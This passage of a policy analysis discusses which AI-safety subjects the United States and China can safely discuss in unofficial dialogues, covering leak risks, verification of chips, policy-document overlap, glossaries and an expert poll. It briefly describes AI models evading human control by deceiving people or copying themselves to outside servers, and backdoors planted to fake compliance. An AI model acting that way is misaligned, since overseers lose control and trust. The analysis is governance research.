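Even here, a technique that depends on the details of a particular model could reveal something about that model. Guest and Williams also concede that many safety insights will contribute at least a little to proliferation, and they leave open how to weigh that against a lower risk of accidents.

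Methods for preventing misuse raise a different problem, because the two governments disagree about what misuse is. China requires generative AI systems to uphold core socialist values. A filter that stops a model from answering questions about nerve agents might also stop it from answering questions about Chinese politics if given a different list of forbidden subjects. Neither of the two harms Guest and Williams describe covers this case, since the filter makes no weapon and reveals no secret, but they advise participants to consider how the other side would use such a technique before they share it.

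They also did not try to say how much a government should give up to avoid leaks. They did not cover espionage against people who attend, or the complaint of some American policymakers that Beijing expects concessions merely for agreeing to talk. Nor did they consider whether American export controls on China belong on an unofficial agenda, so the absence of chip controls from their work is not an argument for excluding the subject.

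### Four risks of working together

Bucknall and colleagues distinguished coordination, in which countries pursue an agreed goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Examples are the statement of shared aims by 27 countries and the European Union at the 2024 Seoul summit, which was coordination, and the joint tests of AI models by the British and American AI safety institutes, which were collaboration. Most unofficial talks involve much less contact than joint testing, so a subject that is risky for joint research may still be suitable for discussion.

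They considered four risks. Joint work could *advance the frontier*, making the world's most capable AI more capable. It could also *help the rival more*, improving the rival's AI relative to one's own. Suppose an American model scores 90 on some test and a Chinese model scores 80. A joint discovery that adds 5 points to each score raises the frontier to 95 but leaves the gap at 10. If the Americans instead share a technique they already use, and it adds 5 points to the Chinese model alone, the frontier stays at 90 and the gap falls to 5. A government that cares about relative gains will mind the second result more, while one that fears AI itself may worry more about the first.

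The third risk is that joint work could *expose secrets* about something other than AI. For instance, two countries estimating how much damage an AI-enabled cyberattack could do to a power grid might have to describe the grid. The last risk is *sabotage*, which includes hiding a backdoor in a shared system and misusing shared equipment.

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of research against these risks, with the following results and reasons.

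| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system and mostly doesn't improve it | Minimal: the parties can check only properties that both already know about | Minimal to moderate: some methods require knowledge of sensitive hardware | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor that fakes compliance |
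| Protocols | Minimal: they set down existing knowledge | Minimal: they can be limited to shared knowledge | Minimal: the parties can avoid national security details | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states sometimes use standards to serve their own interests |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general-purpose tools also help with capabilities research | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools, but its partners might notice | Moderate: building on existing systems may reveal how they work | Moderate: a partner could misuse computing power or insert a backdoor |
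| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: some tests include ways to draw out stronger performance, but the effect on the frontier is small | Minimal to moderate: a rival may learn those ways | Moderate: weapons and cyber tests contain specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint testing may give a rival access to a model, though it would probably be caught misusing it |

Protocols, meaning written procedures and best practices, are the safest area. Examples include safety frameworks for developers, a common definition of an "AI incident" and standards for protecting models from theft. Infrastructure, meaning shared tools and computing power, is the riskiest, though the risk depends heavily on the tool. A shared software package for running tests exposes little, but a jointly owned computing cluster could be used for almost any purpose.

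Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, but that rivals need not avoid the other two. The differences between areas are small. No rating is higher than moderate, and evaluations score only one step worse than verification on three of the risks and the same on sabotage. Each area also covers very different activities. Verification, for example, includes both watermarks that identify AI-generated pictures and inspections of data centres, which a government is likely to view very differently.

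### How far to trust the ratings

These ratings are expert judgements supported by reasoning and examples, but neither group had a record of leaks from past dialogues to check them against. All 22 contributors to the later paper listed Western institutions, as did Guest and Williams, so Chinese experts might rate the subjects differently. A country whose access to chips depends on American policy might worry more about a visit to its data centres and less about a test method it had not yet developed.

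An organiser needs to know how much a meeting would add to what the other side already knows. American and Chinese scientists work together a good deal. In AI safety research, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American papers have no foreign co-author. If the two countries' scientists publish together on a subject every month, a meeting about it would give away little that is new.

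The ratings also don't measure benefits, which Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left for later research. A subject can be safe to discuss and still not be worth the time. Readers can easily miss this limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a scientific exchange on AI safety, cites the Bucknall paper when it lists areas for "mutually-beneficial cooperation". The list includes risk evaluations, one of the two areas that the paper rated as harder. Cooperation on evaluations may well help everyone, but Bucknall and colleagues did not investigate that.

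Political feasibility is a separate matter. Bucknall and colleagues warn that protocols could become more politicised than the other areas, because governments care about what a standard requires even when the text contains no secrets. World Trade Organization rules, for instance, tell countries to use international standards in place of their own. Bucknall and colleagues regard misuse of these rules as the exception, but say the rules have given Chinese actors cover to impose on foreign companies telecommunications standards that those actors had promoted and benefit from. An organiser who chose protocols because they scored best might therefore find that the delegations could speak freely but still not agree.

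### Why evaluation methods are popular but harder to share

Proposals for AI talks often put evaluation methods on the agenda, with good reason. Few developers would knowingly release a dangerous system, so better tests should prevent some accidents. If two countries test in compatible ways, each can use the other's results. They may also need each other's help with language, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Chinese.

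However, a good test for a dangerous capability tries to bring that capability out. If testers ask a model one clumsy question and get a useless answer, they learn very little about what a determined terrorist could get from it. So they look for better prompts or train the model further on the task, which is called fine-tuning. These *elicitation* techniques can be useful well beyond testing. For example, Bucknall and colleagues cite telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Developers later built the same instruction into some of their products.

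Guest and Williams therefore separate tests for offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of bioweapons, from tests for *evasive* capabilities, which would help an AI system escape human control. They would share technical details only for the tests of evasive capabilities. They reason that a rival can use a better bioweapon against you, but it is harder to see how a rival could use an AI system that escapes its own operators.

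That distinction is helpful but not very sharp. One of Guest and Williams's examples of an evasive capability is a model copying itself to a server that its developer doesn't control, and a model that can do this may also be good at breaking into other people's servers. They recognise part of the problem, noting that tests of whether a model can copy itself and operate alone could help anyone who wants to build better AI agents for any purpose. But they also note that if a rival seemed likely to cause an accident and unlikely to attack, sharing even offensive tests might make one's own country safer.

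### One biology test under both screens

Suppose an organiser wants to discuss a test of whether an AI model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. This item has at least four versions, which differ greatly in how much discussing them would give away.

In the fullest version, each side brings its questions, the correct answers, its elicitation techniques and its models' scores. This fails both screens. The techniques would show a rival how to get more dangerous help from its own models, which is proliferation, and the scores would disclose how capable the models are. The questions are also a problem. The political scientist Ben Harack points out in *AI Verification* (2026), an article on checking AI systems without exposing secrets, that a test of a model's insight into biological weapons may itself require such knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues give the same reason for their moderate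 rating on exposing secrets.

Even if the organiser dropped the questions and the scores and kept only the elicitation techniques, the subject would still fail the screening, because a technique that brings out the best answers about pathogens works just as well for someone who wants to use those answers. Guest and Williams add that a country may prefer its rivals to be bad at measuring their own offensive capabilities, because a government that doesn't know what its AI can do will find it harder to plan an attack with it.

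A third version avoids exchanging information by having one side run its secret test on the other's model. The testers would not want to reveal their questions, partly because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass, and the developer would not want to hand over the model. Harack describes a possible solution in which approved code runs on private data and shows each party only the result. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated this with the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The demonstration relied on a family of technologies that includes *confidential computing*, in which hardware keeps data hidden from outsiders while processing it.

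However, those three organisations were not rivals with large teams of hackers. Companies developed confidential computing for commercial purposes, and Harack thinks it would be foolhardy to rely on current versions to withstand a serious attempt by the United States or China to break them. He considers the technology probably adequate for commercial models but not for state secrets. So a private test of a commercial model might soon become acceptable, but a biology test that drew on classified research would not.

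The version that passes both screens concerns the rules around the test. Without anyone having to see the test questions, delegates could discuss when a developer must test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, how much access outside auditors need, and what should happen if the model fails. Guest and Williams include such rules among their lower-risk subjects. Under the later ratings, they count as a protocol, with minimal risk of every kind.

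But each side also learns the least from this version. Both governments could promise to run a rigorous biology test before any release, and neither would know whether the other's test was any good. Delegates could partly solve this by discussing test reliability using harmless material. For example, AI tests are known to give inflated scores when the questions, or very similar ones, have appeared in the model's training data. Two delegations could compare ways of detecting this on an ordinary school biology exam, and each could then apply the better method to its own secret test.

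### Why verification looks easier

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish evaluation from verification by whether anyone learns something new about the system. Finding out what data a developer used to train a model is evaluation, while confirming or refuting the developer's claim that it used a particular dataset is verification. If the developer has already made the claim, a well-designed check reveals only whether it is true. The Open Skies flights followed the same principle by limiting the cameras in advance. A scientists' dialogue in Venice has already proposed joint work on verification.

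Joint work is also especially useful for verification devices, because a country has little reason to trust one that its rival designed alone. By contrast, it can use a good test for bias or errors no matter who wrote it.

That same need for trust makes sabotage a serious worry. A partner in the design could hide a backdoor that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This works better for software than for hardware, because a finished chip is harder to inspect than code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of checks built into AI chips. Its proposed research tasks include finding a way to scan a chip and confirm that it matches its published design.

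Suspicion can end this kind of cooperation even when the technology is sound. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States once considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its nuclear weapons. Pakistan's government worried that the technology might let Washington stop it from using the weapons, and no method available at the time could determine whether it would.

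The favourable rating also applies to research on verification methods. Using those methods on a rival is more intrusive, and a later report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, gives a much better idea of how intrusive it would be. Bucknall, Harack, Trager and others contributed to both this report and the ratings paper, so the report is not an independent check on the ratings, but it adds detail that they lack.

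### Checking a country's computing

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement focus on chips, because chips are physical and much easier to count than ideas or data. Baker and colleagues say inspectors must confirm both that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is and that the country has no large amount of undeclared computing. Their proposal covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which spares smaller users but leaves small-scale misuse unchecked.

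Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance with an AI agreement. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, which either intercept the data passing between chips or measure something physical, such as the chips' power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. The methods that rely on people could start fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that such a government could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

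Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons, because the weapons move around and armies want to keep them secret. Five years is a long time in AI, so there is a case for starting joint research before there is any agreement to verify.

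The verification methods that countries could use soonest are often the ones that would give away the most. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centres can often stand in for tools that don't yet exist. But inspectors would also notice a building's security system and the equipment inside it. Harack and colleagues say that one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system is the fear that inspectors would learn the biotechnology industry's trade secrets.

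### How chip data leads back to export controls

A country has to account for its chips to show that it has no hidden computing. If inspectors know how many chips the country has, which is the hard part, and can explain what most of them are doing, then any secret project can use at most the remainder.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, seven of which include a register of chip locations. The paper uses data from Epoch AI, a research organisation, to assess how much outsiders can already find out. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. In a separate effort limited to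 large sites, Epoch had identified facilities that hold only 15% of the chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing, enough to fill a hundred secret sites with 10,000 chips each. Satellites can usually spot a site of that size if nobody has tried to hide it, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container and has no obvious distinguishing features. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), inspectors who check how chips are used can see only the chips they know about, so they cannot stop a small secret data centre from developing new methods. They can still stop anyone from applying those methods at the large sites under inspection.

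Only the country itself can therefore fill the gaps in outside detection, by declaring what it has and where. Governments have military reasons to refuse. Harack and colleagues note that an army that relies on AI will not want a rival to know where all its chips are. As a possible solution, they describe sealed hardware that reports how the chips are used without revealing their location. That might satisfy an army, but governments would still have commercial and political reasons for secrecy.

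For China, the main political reason is American export controls. The United States wants to know where advanced chips are so that it can catch smugglers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) draws on reports about how banned chips reach China, Nvidia's work on software that verifies a chip's location, and the Chip Security Act, a bill that a US House committee passed in March 2026. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include any smuggled chips, and American investigators could use it to trace the suppliers. Calling the register a neutral safety measure would do little to ease China's suspicion that the United States wants to contain it.

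Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include export controls on AI chips, because a country that signs an agreement could otherwise send chips to one that hasn't. If China joined such an agreement, it would apply these controls too, and it would surely ask why the United States still applied its own controls to China. Koopmanschap and Barten don't address that question. They consider only technical feasibility and did not model how the United States and China would check each other.

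The connection could also help the two sides reach a deal. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how a buyer used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. American companies would earn more, and Washington could still prevent the military uses it worries about. This is close to the invented bargain in which China accepted verification in return for a limited easing of chip controls.

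Organisers who want to keep chip controls off the agenda can still make some progress on verification. Two delegations could design a tamper-proof case for a few chips and invite each other's engineers to try to break into it, without saying how many chips either country owns. They could do the same with power meters. National totals matter only when the method is applied to a whole country. The talks would then also involve Taiwan, because a national chip register would have to track new chips from the factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones.

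## Comparing American and Chinese policy documents

A subject may be safe to discuss but interest neither government. Organisers can partly find out what interests each government by reading what its country has published about AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 such documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, to find subjects on which the two sets agree. An earlier version appeared in January 2025 as the policy paper *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*.

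### How the study measured agreement

The researchers collected the government and company documents in April 2024 and read them in their original languages. They picked out 430 passages and sorted them by subject, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University. The categories included risks, such as bias, and ways of managing risks, such as evaluations.

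For each subject, they graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak, based on how closely the two countries' passages matched. Both governments wrote about privacy, for example, but their passages on it were among the weakest matches.

| Overlap | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Strong | Transparency towards users; reliability; using AI to improve safety; convening stakeholders |
| Moderate | Robustness (working properly in unusual or hostile conditions); bias; interpretability; dangerous capabilities; cybersecurity; evaluations; adversarial testing |
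| Weak | Privacy, liability and information disclosure, among others |

Agreement was high on transparency towards users but low on information disclosure. The two countries seem to agree that people should know when they are dealing with AI, but agree much less on what developers should have to reveal about it. The low agreement on disclosure is a bad sign for verification, which depends on developers revealing information.

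The grades are only approximate. In studies like this, two people often code the same passages separately and measure how often they agree (inter-coder reliability). Siddiqui and colleagues reported no formal measure of this, so another team might have drawn the line between strong and moderate elsewhere. With only 14 American documents, a single text could also greatly affect the results for the American side. Some of the documents came from companies, so a match does not always mean that the two governments agree.

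The researchers excluded international declarations, which diplomats write so that everyone can sign them. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to learn what each country says for its own purposes, but it also removed some of the clearest agreement about advanced AI. Both countries signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that such systems could cause serious harm.

Like Guest and Williams's work on leaks, the study can't show whether export controls belong on an agenda. According to the policy paper, the team excluded subjects that were too sensitive or tied to existing tensions between the two countries.

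### Dangerous capabilities, one at a time

Siddiqui and colleagues graded the match between American and Chinese documents on dangerous capabilities as moderate overall, but found that it varied among CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomy. These were the four dangers OpenAI tracked in its first safety framework, published in December 2023.

Both countries worried about the same harm from CBRN weapons but often classified it differently. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI treated help with such weapons as a capability of the model, and the test was whether the model would make them substantially easier for non-experts to obtain. Chinese texts often listed chemical hazards as content that a chatbot must not produce.

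This difference affects what a tester does. Someone checking for forbidden content asks a dangerous question and passes the model if it refuses. Someone measuring a dangerous capability tests what the model could do if a user got past the refusal. The second test matters more for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing. Two delegations could agree to "test for chemical risks" and then run different tests, each considering the other's irrelevant.

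The American and Chinese documents both addressed cyberattacks, but they overlapped only partly. In February 2024, TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, told providers of generative AI to watch for the risk that people would use it to write malware. Biden's order addressed models that could automatically find and exploit weaknesses in many targets, a much more demanding standard.

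Persuasion is probably the most misleading of the four. OpenAI worried that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale. Chinese regulators already required security assessments of online services that could influence public opinion or mobilise society, but that rule also helped the Communist Party control information. Americans who proposed persuasion as a topic might unintentionally start a discussion of censorship.

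The American and Chinese wording on autonomy was surprisingly close. Biden's order covered models that might evade human control through deception, and TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. However, TC260 did not say how providers should detect these abilities or what they should do if they found them.

### Why dialogues rarely choose the closest matches

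The four strongest matches do not include loss of control, non-state misuse, evaluation methods or verification, the subjects that organisers of safety dialogues usually propose. In February 2026, for instance, Tsinghua's CISS discussed non-state misuse in Munich with both Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, according to *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a report on such misuse and international security.

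Strong overlap may mostly reflect vague language, since hardly any government opposes reliable AI. If so, the overlap should shrink as topics become more specific, and to some extent it does. Reliability scored higher than robustness and adversarial testing, which are closer to engineering work, and dangerous capabilities split into four uneven parts.

Another explanation is that neither country needs the other's help with the topics on which their documents match most closely. China can require a chatbot to identify itself as a machine whatever the United States does, but it can't stop an American model from helping someone make a pathogen that spreads to Shanghai. This explains the interest in misuse and loss of control well, but the interest in evaluations only if the tests are for dangers that cross borders.

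Some of the closest matches may also suit other forums better. The policy paper recommends that governments and companies take reliability, robustness and adversarial testing to technical standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization. It recommends leaving content provenance (ways to show where a picture or text came from) to industry groups. The absence of these topics from a Track II agenda therefore doesn't mean that nobody is discussing them.

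The choice of participants must also explain part of the pattern. Brookings and CISS, for example, invited people who knew about national security. They were unlikely to spend their time on consumer notices, however closely the two countries' rules agreed.

Finally, official documents might have lagged behind the experts. If so, later documents should have moved towards the subjects that the experts chose for the dialogues. Since 2024, Chinese documents have done so, and American documents have done so on cyberattacks. But a lag can't explain why user transparency, which was already in the documents, attracted so little interest.

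The vague language and the lack of any need for a partner seem to me the better explanations, and together they limit what an organiser should infer from the study. Subjects with strong overlap will be easy to discuss, but a meeting may be better spent on a cross-border danger where the documents match only moderately, because there is still something to work out. Kimmel later used the study's list of subjects in a poll that asked experts directly about feasibility. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes the poll.

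### What China has written since

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* in September 2024, five months after Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents. The framework set out four principles, the last of them about openness and international cooperation. TC260 has since added a fifth, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control.

The second version, from September 2025, came much closer to American concerns about dangerous capabilities. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the drafters warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. For loss of control, they suggested "circuit breakers" that people could use in extreme situations. They also discussed the risks of open-weight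 models, including criminals training malicious versions, but did little more than call for better assessment.

Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap". In a commentary reported by China Daily, Wang said the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), appeared on 14 September 2026. Its preface says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself recursively, and calls for vigilance about whether its development will outrun human foresight and control. A new appendix covers managing the risks of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), explained that agents' actions online can now affect the physical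 world.

If someone repeated the study today, the Chinese side would probably score higher on CBRN weapons and autonomy. The framework is only guidance, but Wen expects regulators to use it as a yardstick for companies, and Sheehan and Singer note that China tends to turn such guidance into technical standards quickly. They also caution that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that this is unlikely to change. The framework's second version covered nearly thirty risks, and such a long list makes it hard to tell which ones the Party would spend money or political effort on.

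China's work on testing gives some reason for caution. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) reported that the authorities had begun to build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models. The benchmark addressed concerns including data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Those are real problems, but an American evaluator of biological weapons risk would find little in the benchmark to compare with their own tests.

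### What the United States has written since

American policy changed more abruptly. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, the day the policy paper came out. A new order three days later made it US policy to sustain American dominance in AI. In July 2025, another order required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The two countries' texts on bias had matched moderately well in 2024, but the US government now used the word largely to mean political slant.

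Some of the interest in dangerous models returned in 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that set up a classified process for identifying "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it. The order rules out compulsory licensing and puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, with the government's standards institute in a consulting role. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity.

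The order does not directly mention testing, so this match with China on evaluations may be weaker than it looks. The American testing programme rests mainly on separate agreements between a government centre and five companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Brookings could not tell whether the new access arrangement would feed into that programme or run alongside it.

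The two governments probably agree more than they did in April 2024, at least about which catastrophic dangers exist. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* goes further, arguing that the major powers are beginning to agree on those dangers. However, much of its evidence comes from other countries, and its American evidence includes bills and thresholds still under debate. At a Brookings dialogue in July 2026, some specialists thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Others thought recent American releases had already begun to change the policymakers' minds.

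Both countries supported convening stakeholders, but even this match, one of the strongest, now looks less promising because each government can use the policy against the other. By the summer of 2026, each was convening its own stakeholders. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, none of them Western, according to participants in the Brookings dialogue. The American-led Pax Silica initiative on technology supply chains had 24 signatories.

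### The same word in two languages

Comparing documents also requires that words mean the same thing in both. The best-known difficulty is the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. Chinese regulators also use it for risks from a model's output about politics, so a Chinese "AI safety" test may include questions that an American would regard as censorship.

*Anquan kekong*, usually translated as "secure and controllable", is a more awkward phrase. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names it as part of the guiding principle for the newest framework. In the 2010s, Chinese regulators used it for computer equipment that foreigners could not disrupt or spy through, and American companies feared it was a reason to buy Chinese products instead of theirs. An American safety researcher, however, would naturally take it to mean that people can stop an AI system. It is also unclear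 who would do the controlling. Sheehan and Singer read the 2025 framework as reflecting a fear that AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's.

These differences are sometimes strategic. Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, argues in *人工智能的最大风险是什么?*, an essay on AI's greatest risk, that defining the risk has become part of the competition. Americans stress existential risks from frontier models, which presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. China calls AI safety a global public good, which supports its case that a few countries should not monopolise the rules.

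### Two glossaries instead of one

Participants in the Brookings–CISS dialogue ran into this problem early. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, said at a public event in January 2025 that the lack of shared definitions had limited how precisely each side could understand the other (Brookings, 2025). Dong told China Daily that the point of the side-by-side glossaries was to understand "why we define things differently" (Xu, 2025, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*).

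The first glossaries dealt mainly with weapons and military command. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the American and Chinese teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Chinese team dated its definition of "loss of control" 28 December 2025, and the Americans appear to have added theirs in January 2026.

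The table paraphrases four pairs of definitions. The American ones come from Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the team has since extended. The Chinese definition of loss of control comes from Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), and the other three Chinese definitions come from its *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

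| Term | American team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People can't direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself | A system doesn't follow the objectives people intended, or people can't effectively oversee it and intervene |
| Controllability | People can understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output | People can direct, supervise, suspend or terminate a system, and remain responsible for it |
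| Transparency | How much information people have about a system they are dealing with | People can clearly understand how a system works and decides, provided this doesn't harm national or stakeholders' interests |
| Autonomous weapon | A weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action | Either "acceptable", if it stays under human control, or "unacceptable", if it is lethal, fully autonomous, unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to evolve |

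The Chinese definition of loss of control is broader. Read literally, its first half would include an ordinary malfunction, such as a delivery robot going to the wrong house. The Chinese team also lists terrorists learning from AI how to build weapons of mass destruction under this term, while Americans would call that misuse. The Chinese word, *shikong*, can describe anything that has got out of hand, including dangerous knowledge. An American organiser who offers "loss of control" and "non-state misuse" as separate agenda items may therefore find that Chinese participants prepare the same material for both.

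The American definition of autonomous weapons includes systems that a human operator can override. China's "unacceptable" category covers only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. A treaty banning only unacceptable weapons would permit a weapon that chose its own targets, as long as a human could turn it off. Someone who compared the documents by counting references to human control could easily miss this difference.

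The American team's definition of existential risk is unusual too. Researchers normally use the term for human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, but this glossary also includes events that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population. The figure makes disagreement easier to find, since a Chinese expert can object to 20% much more readily than to an undefined word.

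The glossaries don't commit either government, and the American authors say that official policy would supersede their definitions. But organisers can use the glossaries to spot where an apparent agreement is likely to fail. For example, both countries' documents supported transparency towards users, and the Chinese exception to transparency will rarely matter when a company tells customers they are talking to a machine. It will matter if inspectors ask to see a data centre, because a government could refuse on grounds of national interest and still maintain that it supports transparency.

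## An expert poll and the written proposals for an agenda

Two governments can write about the same danger and still make no progress when their officials meet to discuss it. In September 2026, Kimmel published a poll of experts on which subjects officials might be able to discuss productively. Other specialists in both countries have proposed full agendas and explained what they would leave out.

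### What thirteen experts thought would work

Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible subjects for official US–China talks on AI safety, some taken from the list by Siddiqui and colleagues. Seven of the raters were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other six came from Track II talks and AI safety work. Each person scored every subject from 1 to 5 on two measures. *Feasibility* meant the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress on the subject, given the many ways such talks fail. *Value* meant the subject's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

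The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed on whether it would work. The former officials rated only two subjects above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which Presidents Biden and Xi had already issued a statement. The other was using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software, which is code that anyone can inspect and reuse. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every subject and also considered the subjects more urgent.

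Four subjects led when Kimmel combined feasibility with value:

- CBRN threats (Kimmel also counts explosives) that today's models, or those coming soon, could make easier to carry out
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the three non-nuclear items did well because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align on them. The three also overlap a great deal. A terrorist's use of a chatbot to make a pathogen would fall under all of them, so the poll may have counted one popular subject three times.

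Kimmel recruited the respondents through professional connections and referrals, so they are a convenience sample. There are also so few of them that one person's answer can noticeably change an average. If one of the seven former officials had given a subject 5 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by about 0.4 points. In the group of six, the same change would have raised it by half a point. An organiser should therefore ignore small differences between subjects' averages.

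Chance could also explain a sizeable gap between the two groups. If individual scores have a standard deviation of one point, then even with random samples the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be √(1/7 + 1/6), or about 0.56. A gap of a full point on one subject could easily be due to chance. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly all twelve subjects, but these are not twelve independent results, because the same six people rated every subject and one optimistic respondent would raise the average on all of them.

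The 50% figure also needs careful interpretation because the respondents chose numbers on a five-point scale and did not estimate probabilities. A score just above the middle is therefore not a forecast that talks will probably succeed.

Still, the poll is a useful warning for anyone who mostly meets other Track II participants and might not realise that experienced negotiators expect most of their agenda to fail. The former officials have reason to be pessimistic because they remember talks that collapsed, while people who give up their time for unofficial dialogues presumably believe in them. All seven former officials were American, so the poll doesn't show what Chinese officials would accept. It also didn't cover unofficial talks. A subject that scores badly for governments might suit Track II, where nobody needs to reach an agreement.

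### Four agendas side by side

Unlike the poll scores, the written proposals include reasons, and some of them come from China. Wang and Zhu, at Tsinghua University, wrote *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue* (2024) soon after Biden and Xi had agreed to hold official AI talks. Xiao, also at Tsinghua, published her agenda in September 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to a new official dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander had discussed that dialogue in July.

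The fourth proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Guest and Williams did their work on leaks. It recommends a permanent body that meets regularly. An earlier post from the same institute, Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, gives more detail on what a narrower version would leave out.

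| Subject | Wang and Zhu | Xiao | MacCarthy and Schonander | Godek and Elmgren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state misuse | Joint action against crime and terrorism | First priority, starting with cyberattacks and biology | Not a separate item, but covers help with cyberattacks and weapons | Not a separate item |
| Testing and safeguards | Ways to identify AI-generated video and text | Evaluation methods, testing before release, release practices | Testing, red teaming and ways to keep models under control | Exchange of information on risks and domestic rules |
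| Incidents | Communication to prevent and manage military crises | Emergency contact points | Contact between meetings if something urgent happens | Warning procedures, then a joint review |
| Military uses | Voluntary openness about each side's position | No separate item | Not on the first list | Military subgroups and existing defence channels |
| Export controls | How to avoid their misuse | No item, but no new restrictions just before talks | Excluded | Outside its four functions |
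| What else stays out | Nothing outright, though arms control looks unlikely soon | Any attempt to cover all of AI governance at once | Pressure on open-weight models; Chinese access to American models; red lines, for now | In the earlier version: blame, attacks by governments and wider policy disputes |

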